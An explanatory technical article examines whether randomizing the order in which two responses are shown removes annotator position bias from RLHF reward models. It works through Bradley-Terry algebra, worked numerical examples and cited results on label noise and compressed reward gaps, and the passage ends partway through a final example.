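# Does randomizing response order make position bias harmless for reward learning?

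## Preference labels, reward models and display order

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human preferences, using a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a separate model, the reward model, to score any response, then trains the chatbot to write responses that score well.

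People compare two responses shown side by side or one after the other, and some people's choices depend partly on position. The usual remedy is to randomize the order, on the theory that the position bias then becomes noise and averages out of the scores. Whether that works depends on how the reward model uses each choice.

### From a choice to a score

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator chose. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical task, in which three to five annotators labelled each pair. They had seven options: three grades of preference for Response 1, three for Response 2, and one for pairs in which neither response was valid. The researchers left out a "both are equally good" option to push annotators to look closely at small differences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with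 human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses at once, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs.

To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Give each response a reward, and let the reward gap Δ be the reward of response i minus the reward of response j. The model assumes that i beats j with probability

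σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

Here σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the annotator chooses i, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 4 means 98%. The gap equals the log-odds of that choice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted this model to people's choices between short clips of Atari games and simulated robots. They compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points predicts who wins.

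Training adjusts the scores to predict the labels. Each label adds a penalty of −ln σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one), which is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the other. If annotators chose i over j in 73 of 100 labels, the total penalty is lowest when Δ, the reward of i minus the reward of j, is ln(73/27), or about 1. The model therefore recovers the gap that would lead annotators to choose i 73% of the time.

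*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that in reward modeling each response is typically compared with only one other response, once. The reward model can still learn from features that many responses share. Any averaging out of position bias therefore has to happen across different pairs that resemble each other, because almost no pair is labeled more than once.

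A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would change none of them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose the zero point themselves, and they set it so that the labelers' own demonstration answers averaged 0.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a default design in which a language model with one small extra layer takes the prompt and a single response as input and outputs a number. The model scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, and the two scores are combined only in the loss. This is a pointwise reward model, and its input does not include the display order. Pairwise reward models take both responses in sequence, so their input does have an order, and they have problems of their own. According to Lambert, most preference tuning of language models still uses Bradley-Terry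 models. He also notes that synthetic labels have become common, but that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

The developer then uses the scores to improve a language model, called the policy. Ouyang and colleagues trained their policy with reinforcement learning to increase the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A method that needs less training is to draw several responses and keep the one that scores highest.

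*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular method that trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. The paper showed that a policy already implies a reward for each response, equal to a constant β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The method puts this implied reward into the same Bradley-Terry likelihood. Flaws in the labels therefore still affect the policy through that likelihood, without a separate reward model in between.

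### The coin has to come before the annotator looks

Position bias is an annotator's tendency to choose a response because of its place in the display. In *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) trace the finding to work from 1969. Position bias can be hard to distinguish from a difference in response quality. In the HelpSteer2 data, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether annotators favored the later response or whether stronger models had written more of the responses in that position.

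Randomizing display order means flipping a coin, before the annotator sees a pair, to decide which response appears first. Researchers do this routinely. The user study for *SIPO* (2025), a method for tuning image generators, randomized each model's side of the screen for every sample. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024) randomized the order in which annotators listened to the responses.

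Shuffling the response columns of a finished dataset often goes by nearly the same name as randomizing the order in which annotators see the responses, but it has no effect on a pointwise reward model. If an interface always puts model A's response on the left and model B's on the right, the two models write equally well, and annotators choose the left response 60% of the time, then A has 60 wins in every 100 pairs. Shuffling the columns changes some rows from "A, B, first one won" to "B, A, second one won", but A still has its 60 wins, and the reward model learns a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in favour of whatever distinguishes A's writing. If a coin flip had decided the display order of each pair, A would have won 60% of the pairs in which it stood on the left and 40% of the rest, or 50% overall.

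Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. Swapping two responses reverses both the sign of the reward gap and the label, so the training loss doesn't change. They use this to treat one-sided label errors as equivalent to symmetric errors at the average error rate. This equivalence does not correct the bias from a fixed display order. The average is taken over the whole file, but in the example every error favors model A, and reordering the columns does not make any of them favor B.

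The effect of position bias depends on how often people saw each response, or each kind of response, first. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) derives this for a Bradley-Terry model with one shared position term. A change in that term moves an item's score in proportion to a weighted average with +1 for every pair in which the item came first and −1 for every pair in which it came second, so the score of an item that came first about half the time barely changes. Shuffling columns afterwards can't change how often each response was shown first, and those counts can't be recovered if the file keeps only "chosen" and "rejected".

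### Two simple models of the bias

The shift model adds b to the log-odds of the response that appears first, where b is negative if annotators lean towards the second response. An annotator who sees i first chooses it with probability σ(Δ + b), and one who sees i second chooses it with probability σ(Δ − b). *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) discusses the same idea as the order effect in taste tests and home advantage in sport. Its version, which goes back to Davidson and Beaver (1977), multiplies the strength of the first item by a factor γ, so b = ln γ.

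The first-choice share q is how often annotators choose the first-shown response when the two are equally good. In the shift model q = σ(b), so a q of 60% gives b = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If response i is better than j by a gap of 1, annotators without position bias would choose i 73.1% of the time. With this bias, they choose i 80.3% of the time when it comes first, because its odds rise by half, and 64.4% of the time when it comes second, because its odds fall by a third.

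In the lapse model, the annotator instead ignores the content and picks the first response in a share λ of comparisons, and follows σ(Δ) in the rest. Response i then wins with probability λ + (1 − λ)σ(Δ) when shown first and (1 − λ)σ(Δ) when shown second. For equally good responses, q = (1 + λ)/2, so the same 60% corresponds to a lapse rate of 20%. At that rate, with a gap of 1, i wins 78.5% of the time when shown first and 58.5% when shown second.

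Both models agree exactly on equally good responses and come apart as the gap grows:

| Reward gap Δ | No bias | Shift, i first | Shift, i second | Lapse, i first | Lapse, i second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 80.3% | 64.4% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 98.8% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 78.6% |

In the bottom row, order matters by 1.5 percentage points under the shift model and by 20 points under the lapse model. A bonus of 0.41 barely helps a terrible response, but an annotator who isn't reading may still choose it. With a lapse rate of 20%, even a perfect response wins at most 80% of the time from second place. Easy pairs are therefore the most useful for telling which model fits a given group of annotators.

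Variants of the lapse model have been in use for years. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, reasoning that people make some errors at a constant rate however much better one option is. These random answers favour neither position. Bugakova and colleagues model position bias more directly. In their model, each worker gives an honest Bradley-Terry answer with some probability and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features of the task, such as which item is on the left. They estimate both tendencies for each worker, partly because discarding every label from a biased worker would also discard good ones, since some workers are biased only when tired or confused.

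Real annotators probably do some of both. An annotator who reads carefully but tends to pick the left response when undecided fits the shift model, while one who clicks through the last fifty tasks of the day fits the lapse model.

### Four things "harmless" can mean

Position bias could do at least four kinds of harm even when response order is randomized, and the same set of labels can avoid some of them but not others. People who call the bias harmless rarely say which kind they mean.

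The most modest claim is that the learned reward still ranks responses correctly, meaning that if i is truly better than j, i gets the higher score. This is enough for some purposes, such as keeping the best of several responses, which uses only the order of the scores. Sun and colleagues argue more broadly that a reward model only has to be right up to a transformation that preserves order. Nishimori and colleagues prove that any reward with the correct ranking leads, under the usual penalized training, to a policy better than the starting one, but their theorem does not establish how much better.

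On a stricter reading of "harmless", the gaps between rewards must keep their relative size, because reinforcement learning with a drift penalty uses the gaps themselves. In the formula that Rafailov and colleagues start from, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the true gaps in two pairs are 1 and 4, and the learned gaps are 0.8 and 3.2. Lowering β by a fifth then gives exactly the policy that the true gaps would give. If the learned gaps are 0.8 and 2, no choice of β corrects both, and the policy will favor the better response too weakly in the second pair compared with the first, even though the ranking is correct in both cases.

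People who study annotation worry most that the bias favours a kind of response, such as longer ones or ones with more formatting. Bias that affects all responses equally makes the reward noisier, but bias that favours one kind trains the policy to produce it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept training on a weak preference, such as that of an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts. They object to variation that tracks features a model should not learn, such as presentation order.

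Finally, labels that are right on average may still carry less information each, so the developer has to buy more of them to reach the same accuracy. Lambert puts a smaller data contract at around $500,000, so wasting even a tenth of it would cost about $50,000.

In the extreme case, an annotator always clicks the left response without reading either one. If display order is random, every label is a fair coin flip. The labels don't favour any kind of response, but they also contain no information about which response is better, so the money spent on them is wasted.

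## What random order cancels

An annotator who always clicks the left response wastes money, but most annotators read at least some of what they judge. If the display order is random, their labels favour the better response in every pair, no matter how strong their position bias is. This is the best argument for calling the bias harmless, and it needs few assumptions about how annotators behave.

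### The pooled preference probability

In the shift model, response i wins with probability σ(Δ + b) when it appears first and σ(Δ − b) when it appears second. A fair coin makes the two orders equally likely, so overall it wins with probability

P(Δ) = ½[σ(Δ + b) + σ(Δ − b)].

This is the pooled preference probability. A pointwise reward model learns from it, because the model never sees which order produced a given label.

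When the two responses are tied (Δ = 0), P = ½[σ(b) + σ(−b)], which is one half for any b because σ(b) and σ(−b) add up to 1. Both terms rise with Δ, so P does too, and it is above one half exactly when i is the better response. Swapping i and j turns Δ into −Δ, and P(−Δ) = 1 − P(Δ), so neither response has an advantage.

With the 60% first-choice share used earlier (b ≈ 0.41) and a gap of 1, i wins 80.3% of the time when shown first and 64.4% when shown second, which averages to 72.4%. An annotator without position bias would choose it 73.1% of the time. For an extreme annotator who picks the first response in 99% of ties, the same gap gives i a win rate of 99.6% when shown first and 2.7% when shown second, which averages to 51.2%. The better response still wins more than half the time, but it would take many labels to detect this.

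The lapse model gives the same ranking, with a pooled probability of λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(Δ). For a lapse rate λ of 20% and a gap Δ of 1, this probability is 68.5%.

The ranking doesn't depend on either model. Let f(Δ) be the chance that an annotator chooses the first-shown response when it is better than the other by Δ. If response i is better by Δ, it wins under random order with probability ½[f(Δ) + 1 − f(−Δ)], which is above one half whenever f(Δ) is larger than f(−Δ). Random order therefore preserves the ranking as long as the annotator chooses the first response more often when it is better than when it is worse by the same margin. The argument requires the same f for both responses, so it fails if, for example, the annotator's bias is stronger when the longer response comes first.

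Position bias affected search engines long before chatbots. In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims cite a user study with Google results in which people clicked the top result in 19 of 56 cases and the one below it in 13, even though experts had judged the lower one more relevant. To correct for this bias, they grouped neighbouring results into pairs and swapped each pair with 50% probability before showing the page. For two results i and j, they then compared how often users clicked i when it was just below j with how often they clicked j when it was just below i. Being in the lower position affects both results equally, so the more relevant one gets more clicks.

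Their proof assumes that a result's own relevance affects its clicks more than the relevance of the result above it does. They checked this on a live search engine for academic papers, over about three months and 44,399 queries, by planting the fiftieth result among the top ones. In the lower place of a pair, the planted result drew significantly fewer clicks than results from the original top of the list. They also note that an earlier method, which inferred preferences from the results users skipped in a fixed, unrandomized order, tended to learn the reverse of whatever ranking users had seen.

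### From one-sided errors to symmetric ones

Nishimori and colleagues start from labelling errors instead of log-odds. They code the true preference as +1 if the first-listed response is better and −1 if the second is. An annotator records a true +1 as −1 with probability ε_p and a true −1 as +1 with probability ε_n, where both rates are below one half. If annotators lean towards the first response, ε_n is larger than ε_p.

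Swapping the two responses in a comparison reverses both the reward gap and the label, so swapping the responses in each row of the finished dataset with probability one half doesn't change the loss of any reward model.

Flipping does change the error rates. Suppose the first-listed response was truly better in a share π of the original rows. In the flipped file, a true +1 is either an original +1 that stayed put, with error rate ε_p, or an original −1 that traded places, with error rate ε_n. The average error rate is then

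πε_p + (1 − π)ε_n,

and the same calculation gives the same rate for a true −1. This is their Lemma 1: for training purposes, one-sided errors are equivalent to symmetric errors at the average rate.

In the paper's worked example, π is 0.8, ε_p is 0 and ε_n is 0.5. Out of 1,000 pairs, the first response is better in 800, and all of those labels are right. It is worse in the other 200, and half of those labels are wrong. The overall error rate is 100 in 1,000, or 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. After the random flip, the better response comes first in about 500 pairs and second in about 500, with about 50 errors in each group.

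Symmetric errors are easier to handle if the loss is also symmetric, meaning that its values for a gap z and for −z always add up to the same constant K. The sigmoid loss, σ(−z), is an example. If a fraction ε of labels is wrong, a reward model whose loss on clean labels is R has an expected loss on the noisy labels of (1 − ε)R + ε(K − R), which equals (1 − 2ε)R + εK. For any ε below one half, this rises with R, so the reward model with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on clean ones. This is their Proposition 1, which builds on *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015).

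Their Theorem 1 shows that if the learned rewards rank responses correctly, training with the drift penalty always raises the average true reward, because it moves probability from truly worse responses to truly better ones. The increase can be small. For example, if β = 1 and three responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 start out equally likely, the average true reward starts at 1. Training on the true rewards raises it to 1.58, but training on learned rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which have the same order, raises it to only 1.07.

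### The usual loss has weaker guarantees

Most reward models use the logistic loss, −ln σ(z), which isn't symmetric, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply to them. But van Rooyen and colleagues start from the formula for labels that flip at a constant rate ρ, which changes the chance η of a positive label to (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ. A chance of one half stays the same, and a chance above one half stays above it. A model flexible enough to fit any pattern therefore still ranks every pair correctly, with logistic loss or most other common losses. This can fail with less flexible models. van Rooyen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Long and Servedio, who constructed data on which any nonzero rate of uniform flips reduces a linear model with this kind of loss to random guessing.

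The formula is exactly the pooled probability of the lapse model, with ρ = λ/2. Under random display order, annotators who lapse on 20% of comparisons are equivalent to careful annotators whose labels flip 10% of the time. The shift model matches less closely because its equivalent flip rate depends on the pair. With b ≈ 0.41, that rate is 2% near a tie and 0.15% at a gap of 4.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, study rewards that are weighted sums of features. If label flips are independent of the features, and the features are spread evenly in all directions, the logistic fit with unlimited data shrinks the weights but keeps their proportions. In their simulations, with 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, the fitted weights pointed 0.38 radians (22 degrees) away from the true ones on average, compared with 0.15 radians with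 clean labels. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the error grew to 0.59 radians.

Nishimori and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that a reward model trained with any of a broad class of losses, including logistic loss, learns the right ranking as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. But the proof requires that a single set of scores can reach the lowest possible loss on every pair at once. This holds for sigmoid loss, and for logistic loss if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but labels from lapsing annotators don't follow that model.

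Suppose response i's true reward is 4 above k's, j's is 1.9 above m's, and m's is 1.9 above k's, so i is better than j by 0.2. Annotators with a 20% lapse rate compare i with k, j with m, and m with k, with the response order randomized. They choose i over k 88.6% of the time, so the logistic loss fits a gap of 2.05. In each of the other two comparisons, they choose the better response 79.6% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 1.36. This puts j 2.72 above k, and therefore 0.67 above i. Adding a few direct comparisons between i and j would barely change these scores. Under the shift model with the same first-choice share, the fitted gaps above k are 3.92 for i and 3.68 for j, so i stays ahead.

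So random order protects the ranking of any two responses that annotators compare directly. It gives less protection to the scores of responses linked only through comparisons with other responses, and most responses in preference data appear in a single comparison.

### What the noise experiments measured

Nishimori and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they generated 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, set each image's reward to its digit, drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and trained a small network to score the images. They measured accuracy as how often the network gave the larger digit the higher score. In the second, they trained Llama-3.2 3B, a small language model, on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic's HH and UltraFeedback. They compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses logistic loss, with a version that uses sigmoid loss,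 and scored each trained model by how often GPT-4o-mini preferred its response to a reference response.

| Labels flipped | Digits, logistic | Digits, sigmoid | HH, DPO | HH, sigmoid | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 84.5% | 85.8% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 81.8% | 84.4% | 58.3% | 63.5% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 80.9% | 81.5% | 83.9% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
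| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 82.1% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

For the language models, the standard deviation across ten random seeds was between 1.0 and 1.5 points. The published version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes the method's performance in high-noise settings as "competitive or higher" compared with existing robust methods, which fits the modest differences here.

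A flip rate of 20% corresponds to a lapse rate of 40%, or a first-choice share of 70%, which is a severe position bias. At that rate, DPO lost 2.7 points on one dataset and 2.0 on the other. The digit network lost 16 points with logistic loss, although the ranking is perfectly recoverable in theory. The theory assumes unlimited data, and a network that trains on the same 10,000 pairs a hundred times probably memorizes many of the wrong labels.

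The researchers flipped labels at random regardless of which response came first, so all of this noise was symmetric. The experiments therefore show what happens to labels when display order has been randomized. They don't test whether one-sided errors in a fixed display order are harmless.

### A fixed order breaks the argument

They aren't, and we can show this with the lemma's arithmetic. In the earlier example, an interface always put model A's response first, and A won 60% of its comparisons with an equally good model B. Annotators would produce the same figure if they flipped 20% of the labels that would have gone against the first response. Out of 1,000 comparisons, A would win 500 without any flips and gain another 100 from the 500 it would have lost.

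Here π is 0.5, ε_p is 0 and ε_n is 0.2, so by Lemma 1 this is equivalent to symmetric noise at a rate of 10%. But symmetric noise leaves an even split even, and A has 60% of the wins. Shuffling the columns of the file shows where the trouble lies:

| Row after shuffling | Truly better | Comparisons | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | 250 | 0 |
| A, B | B | 250 | 50 |
| B, A | A | 250 | 0 |
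| B, A | B | 250 | 50 |

The first-listed response is truly better in 500 rows, and the second is truly better in the other 500. In each group, 50 labels are wrong. That 10% error rate on each side is consistent with the lemma, but all 100 wrong labels go against B.

The lemma averages errors over the whole file, but van Rooyen and colleagues require the same flip rate for every example. The error rate depended only on which response was better before the shuffle, but now depends on which model wrote the response in each column. Proposition 1 therefore no longer follows, even with a symmetric loss. If B were slightly better, so that careful annotators chose it 55% of the time, A would still win 45% + 0.2 × 55% = 56% of the labels, and a reward model would learn the wrong ranking.

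Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the noise doesn't depend on the pair, and note that real errors are more common when the responses are similar. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call the assumption ungrounded and let the flip rate vary with the length of the responses, how predictable their text is and the gap in reward. Extra errors on hard pairs make the labels noisier, but they don't reverse a ranking as long as they affect both responses equally and their rate stays below one half. A fixed order is harmful because it pushes all the errors in the same direction.

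### What the coin supplies

Setting the response order by a fair coin flip before the annotator looks makes the errors symmetric within each pair. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator would choose response i. When i comes first, it wins with probability p(1 − ε_p) + (1 − p)ε_n. When it comes second, it wins with probability p(1 − ε_n) + (1 − p)ε_p. The average is p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, where ε is the mean of the two error rates. This is the symmetric noise assumed in Proposition 1. In the example where B is better 55% of the time, A would win 56% of labels when shown first and 36% when shown second, or 46% overall, so B would correctly rank higher.

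A slight imbalance in which response appears first does little harm. If A and B are equally good, the first response wins 60% of the time, and A appears first in 55% of comparisons, then A wins 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 40% = 51% of them.

AI judges also need randomized response order. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a language model ranked five responses at a time, shown in a new random order on every call. Each display position received between 17.9% and 22.4% of first places, whereas a judge with no position bias would give each about 20%.

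Randomizing response order during training, after annotators have made their choices, solves a different problem. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes a pairwise reward model whose developers shuffled the two responses in each training example so that the model wouldn't learn to favour its first input. That is sensible for a pairwise model, but it leaves any bias in the annotators' choices unchanged.

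Recording the display order helps only if both orders occur. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes software that estimates an order effect together with each item's strength. But if A always comes first, the labels depend only on Δ + b, the sum of the real gap and the order shift. A 60% win rate then fits two equal models with a shift of 0.41 as well as it fits unbiased annotators and a real gap of 0.41, and collecting more data this way cannot distinguish the two cases.

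Randomizing order also does not remove a bias that follows the response instead of the position. As an example of one-sided noise, Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who systematically prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. This annotator would choose GPT-4's response whether it came first or second.

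## How the remaining noise compresses reward gaps

With random display order, annotators still choose the better response more often in a direct comparison, but the margin isn't restored to what careful annotators would have given it. For a single pair, a reward model fits the log-odds of the preference probability. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that these log-odds equal the true reward gap only if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Labels from biased annotators follow the pooled probability instead.

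Suppose the bias is large, with b = 2, so annotators choose the first response in 88% of ties, and response i is better than j by a gap of 1. Annotators choose i 95.3% of the time when it comes first and 26.9% when it comes second. In log-odds, these are 3 and −1, which average to 1, the true gap. But a pointwise reward model learns from the average of the percentages, 61.1%, whose log-odds are only 0.45. More than half of the gap disappears because pooling the two orders averages probabilities instead of log-odds.

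### The learned gap under a shift

The general formula takes a few lines of algebra. The two win probabilities are

σ(Δ + b) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + e^(−b)) and σ(Δ − b) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + e^b).

Let cosh b stand for the average of e^b and e^(−b), which is 1 when there is no bias and grows with a bias in either direction. Putting both fractions over the common denominator D = e^(2Δ) + 2e^Δ cosh b + 1 and averaging them gives

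P = e^Δ(e^Δ + cosh b) / D and 1 − P = (1 + e^Δ cosh b) / D.

Dividing one by the other cancels D, and taking the logarithm gives the learned gap:

L(Δ) = Δ + ln[(e^Δ + cosh b) / (1 + e^Δ cosh b)].

Without bias, the fraction is 1 and the learned gap equals the true one. With bias and a positive Δ, the fraction is below 1, so the learned gap is smaller than the true one.

When two responses are nearly tied, position bias shrinks the learned reward gap by a constant factor. A small advantage Δ raises i's chance of winning by about Δ × q(1 − q) in either display order, where q is the first-choice share. Without bias the increase would be Δ/4, so the learned gap is 4q(1 − q) times the true one. That factor is 0.96 for a first-choice share of 60%, 0.84 for 70% and 0.64 for 80%. Mild bias therefore shrinks the gap very little, but the effect grows quickly as the bias increases.

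When one response is much better than the other, annotators rarely choose the worse one, and the learned gap falls short of the true gap by a fixed amount, ln cosh b. The bias multiplies the odds of choosing the worse response by e^b when it comes first and by e^(−b) when it comes second, so on average the odds rise by a factor of cosh b. The shortfall is 0.08 at a first-choice share of 60%, 0.32 at 70% and 0.75 at 80%. A shortfall of 0.75 is large relative to a true gap of 1.5 but minor relative to a gap of 8.

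### Gaps that no longer add up

In a Bradley-Terry model, reward gaps add, so if i is better than j by 1 and j is better than k by 1, then i is better than k by 2. With b = 2, the pooled log-odds are 0.45 for each gap of 1, so the log-odds for i against k would be 0.90 if the pooled data fit the model. They are actually 1.05, so no set of three scores can produce all three values.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that preference data fit a Bradley-Terry model if and only if each response can be given a positive strength such that the odds in every comparison equal the ratio of the two strengths. In the example, the odds are 1.57 for each step, so they should be 1.57 × 1.57 = 2.46 for the direct comparison, but they are 2.86.

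*Mind the Gap* points out that no single score per response can capture cyclic preferences, in which people prefer i to j, j to k and k to i. Position bias under random order doesn't create such cycles, because the pooled probability always rises with the true gap. The ranking stays consistent, but the measured distances between responses conflict. The conflict is tiny at a first-choice share of 60%, where two true gaps of 1 are measured as 1.93 in total and the direct comparison gives 1.94.

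### The ceiling under lapses

Annotators who sometimes ignore the content compress the gaps in a different way. In the lapse model, the pooled probability is λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(Δ), and its log-odds are

L(Δ) = ln[((1 − λ/2)e^Δ + λ/2) / ((λ/2)e^Δ + 1 − λ/2)].

Response i can't win more than 1 − λ/2 of its comparisons, however good it is. At a lapse rate λ of 10%, that limit is 95%, so the learned gap can't exceed ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. At 20%, the gap can't exceed 2.20. Near a tie, the learned gap is about 1 − λ times the true gap.

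This table gives the learned gap for the two models at matching first-choice shares, which correspond to lapse rates of 20% and 60%.

| True gap | Shift, q = 60% | Lapse, q = 60% | Shift, q = 80% | Lapse, q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.42 | 1.44 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 3.92 | 2.05 | 3.28 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 5.92 | 2.18 | 5.25 | 0.84 |

At a first-choice share of 60%, a shift is almost harmless, but lapses are not. A reward model trained on labels from lapsing annotators learns nearly the same gap whether the true gap is 4 or 6. The learned gaps also fail to add up, in the opposite direction from before. Two true gaps of 2 are learned as a total of 2.83, while a direct comparison across the full gap of 4 gives 2.05. Measuring bias on evenly matched responses is therefore not enough to determine how badly the reward gaps are compressed.

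The ceiling applies to symmetric errors from any cause, including position bias. Random display order makes the one-sided errors that Nishimori and colleagues studied symmetric within each pair. If these errors occur at an average rate of ε, the learned gap can't exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε).

A developer who knows the lapse rate can remove the ceiling by including lapses in the model that predicts the labels. Christiano and colleagues did this by assuming that 10% of answers were random. Their model gives a hopeless option a 5% chance of winning, so it can fit those wins without shrinking the reward gap. The standard loss for reward models omits this correction, which is only as good as the assumed lapse rate.

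### What training settles on

If no set of scores fits the labels exactly, training has to trade off errors on some pairs against errors on others. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of a penalty on each pair in the data. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true preference probability and the one that the scores predict, which measures the extra loss from predicting the wrong probability. Each pair is weighted by how often annotators compared it, so the learned rewards depend on which comparisons the developer collected.

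Suppose three responses have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and annotators have a lapse rate of 20%. The true gap between the best and worst responses is 4, but the gap the model learns depends on which pairs the annotators compare, even if they behave identically. If they compare only neighbours, the model learns two gaps of 1.42 and puts the best response 2.83 above the worst. If nearly all the comparisons are between the best and the worst, the learned gap is about 2.05. If they compare all three pairs equally often, it is 2.43. In that case the model predicts that the better of two neighbours wins 77% of the time, when the true rate is 80%, and that the best response beats the worst 92% of the time, when the true rate is 89%. Lapses reversed a ranking in the earlier example in the same way, with one response benefiting from a chain of small steps.

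Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with 16 items. They built two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, one that followed a Bradley-Terry model and one that deviated from it for reasons other than position bias. They then trained small networks on up to 131,072 comparisons. The learned scores approached the best-fitting ones on both sets, but the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points on the second set, compared with 2.8 on the first. More data brings the model closer to the best-fitting scores, but those scores don't match the second set's preferences.

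Sometimes the compromise is harmless because it keeps the rewards in proportion. In the example with rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and equal numbers of comparisons, the learned scores are 2.43, 1.21 and 0. Luo and colleagues' result, that random flips shrink the weights of a linear reward but keep their proportions, is a more general case. A model with few parameters can't shrink some gaps more than others, so uneven compression in the labels can produce roughly even compression in the rewards. But a flexible model that fits each pair closely will reproduce the unevenness.

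These calculations assume enough data to learn the probabilities accurately, and real reward models may have far less. Pukdee and colleagues also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets and found average margins between 8.8 and 11.3. If these are ordinary reward gaps, they imply more than 99.9% certainty about which response people would choose, well above any ceiling that realistic annotators would produce. The models were probably overconfident because they saw each pair only once. Label noise shrinks reward gaps while overconfident fitting widens them, so the net effect on any particular model is hard to predict.

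Smaller gaps are also harder to learn from limited data. In another experiment, Pukdee and colleagues spaced the true scores evenly without changing their order, which widened the smallest gaps. Networks trained on the evenly spaced scores ranked items more accurately, especially with few comparisons, and the advantage was greatest for the closest pairs. Compression has the opposite effect, and biased labels also lose information.

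### What the policy does with compressed gaps

Compression matters most when a developer uses the rewards to train a policy. Under the drift penalty described earlier, a KL penalty with strength β, a reward gap of Δ adds Δ/β to the log-odds of producing the better response. Direct preference optimization uses the same relation in reverse. In *A-IPO* (2025), a variant of that method, the log-odds of a preference equal β times the policy's change in log-odds, plus a term for how well each response matches the user's intent. In either case, if the learned gap is half the true one, the policy's log-odds change by half as much.

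Retuning β fixes this when every gap shrinks by the same factor, as in the earlier example with gaps of 1 and 4. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models noisy labellers by dividing every reward gap by a temperature T. Doubling T halves every gap, so labellers who got a pair right 90% of the time now get it right only 75% of the time. If there are enough labels to learn the halved gaps accurately, halving β corrects for this. A developer who chooses β by trying several values and comparing the results would make this correction without knowing about the bias.

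Position bias acts much like a higher temperature if most pairs are nearly even. Under the shift model, a first-choice share of 80% multiplies gaps by 0.64 near a tie and by 0.66 at a gap of 1, which is close to the effect of raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.5. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes a method that uses preferences to correct a faulty reward function. In tests in a small simulated grid world, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 didn't affect the method's performance, but raising it to 2 did. Near a tie, temperatures of 1.1 and 2 match first-choice shares of about 65% and 85%.

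When the data mix close pairs with lopsided ones, retuning leaves an error, and its size depends on the kind of bias. Suppose a policy answers two prompts, each with two responses that start out equally likely. The true reward gap is 1 for the first prompt and 4 for the second, and β is 1. Training on the true rewards would make the policy choose the better response 73.1% of the time on the first prompt and 98.2% on the second.

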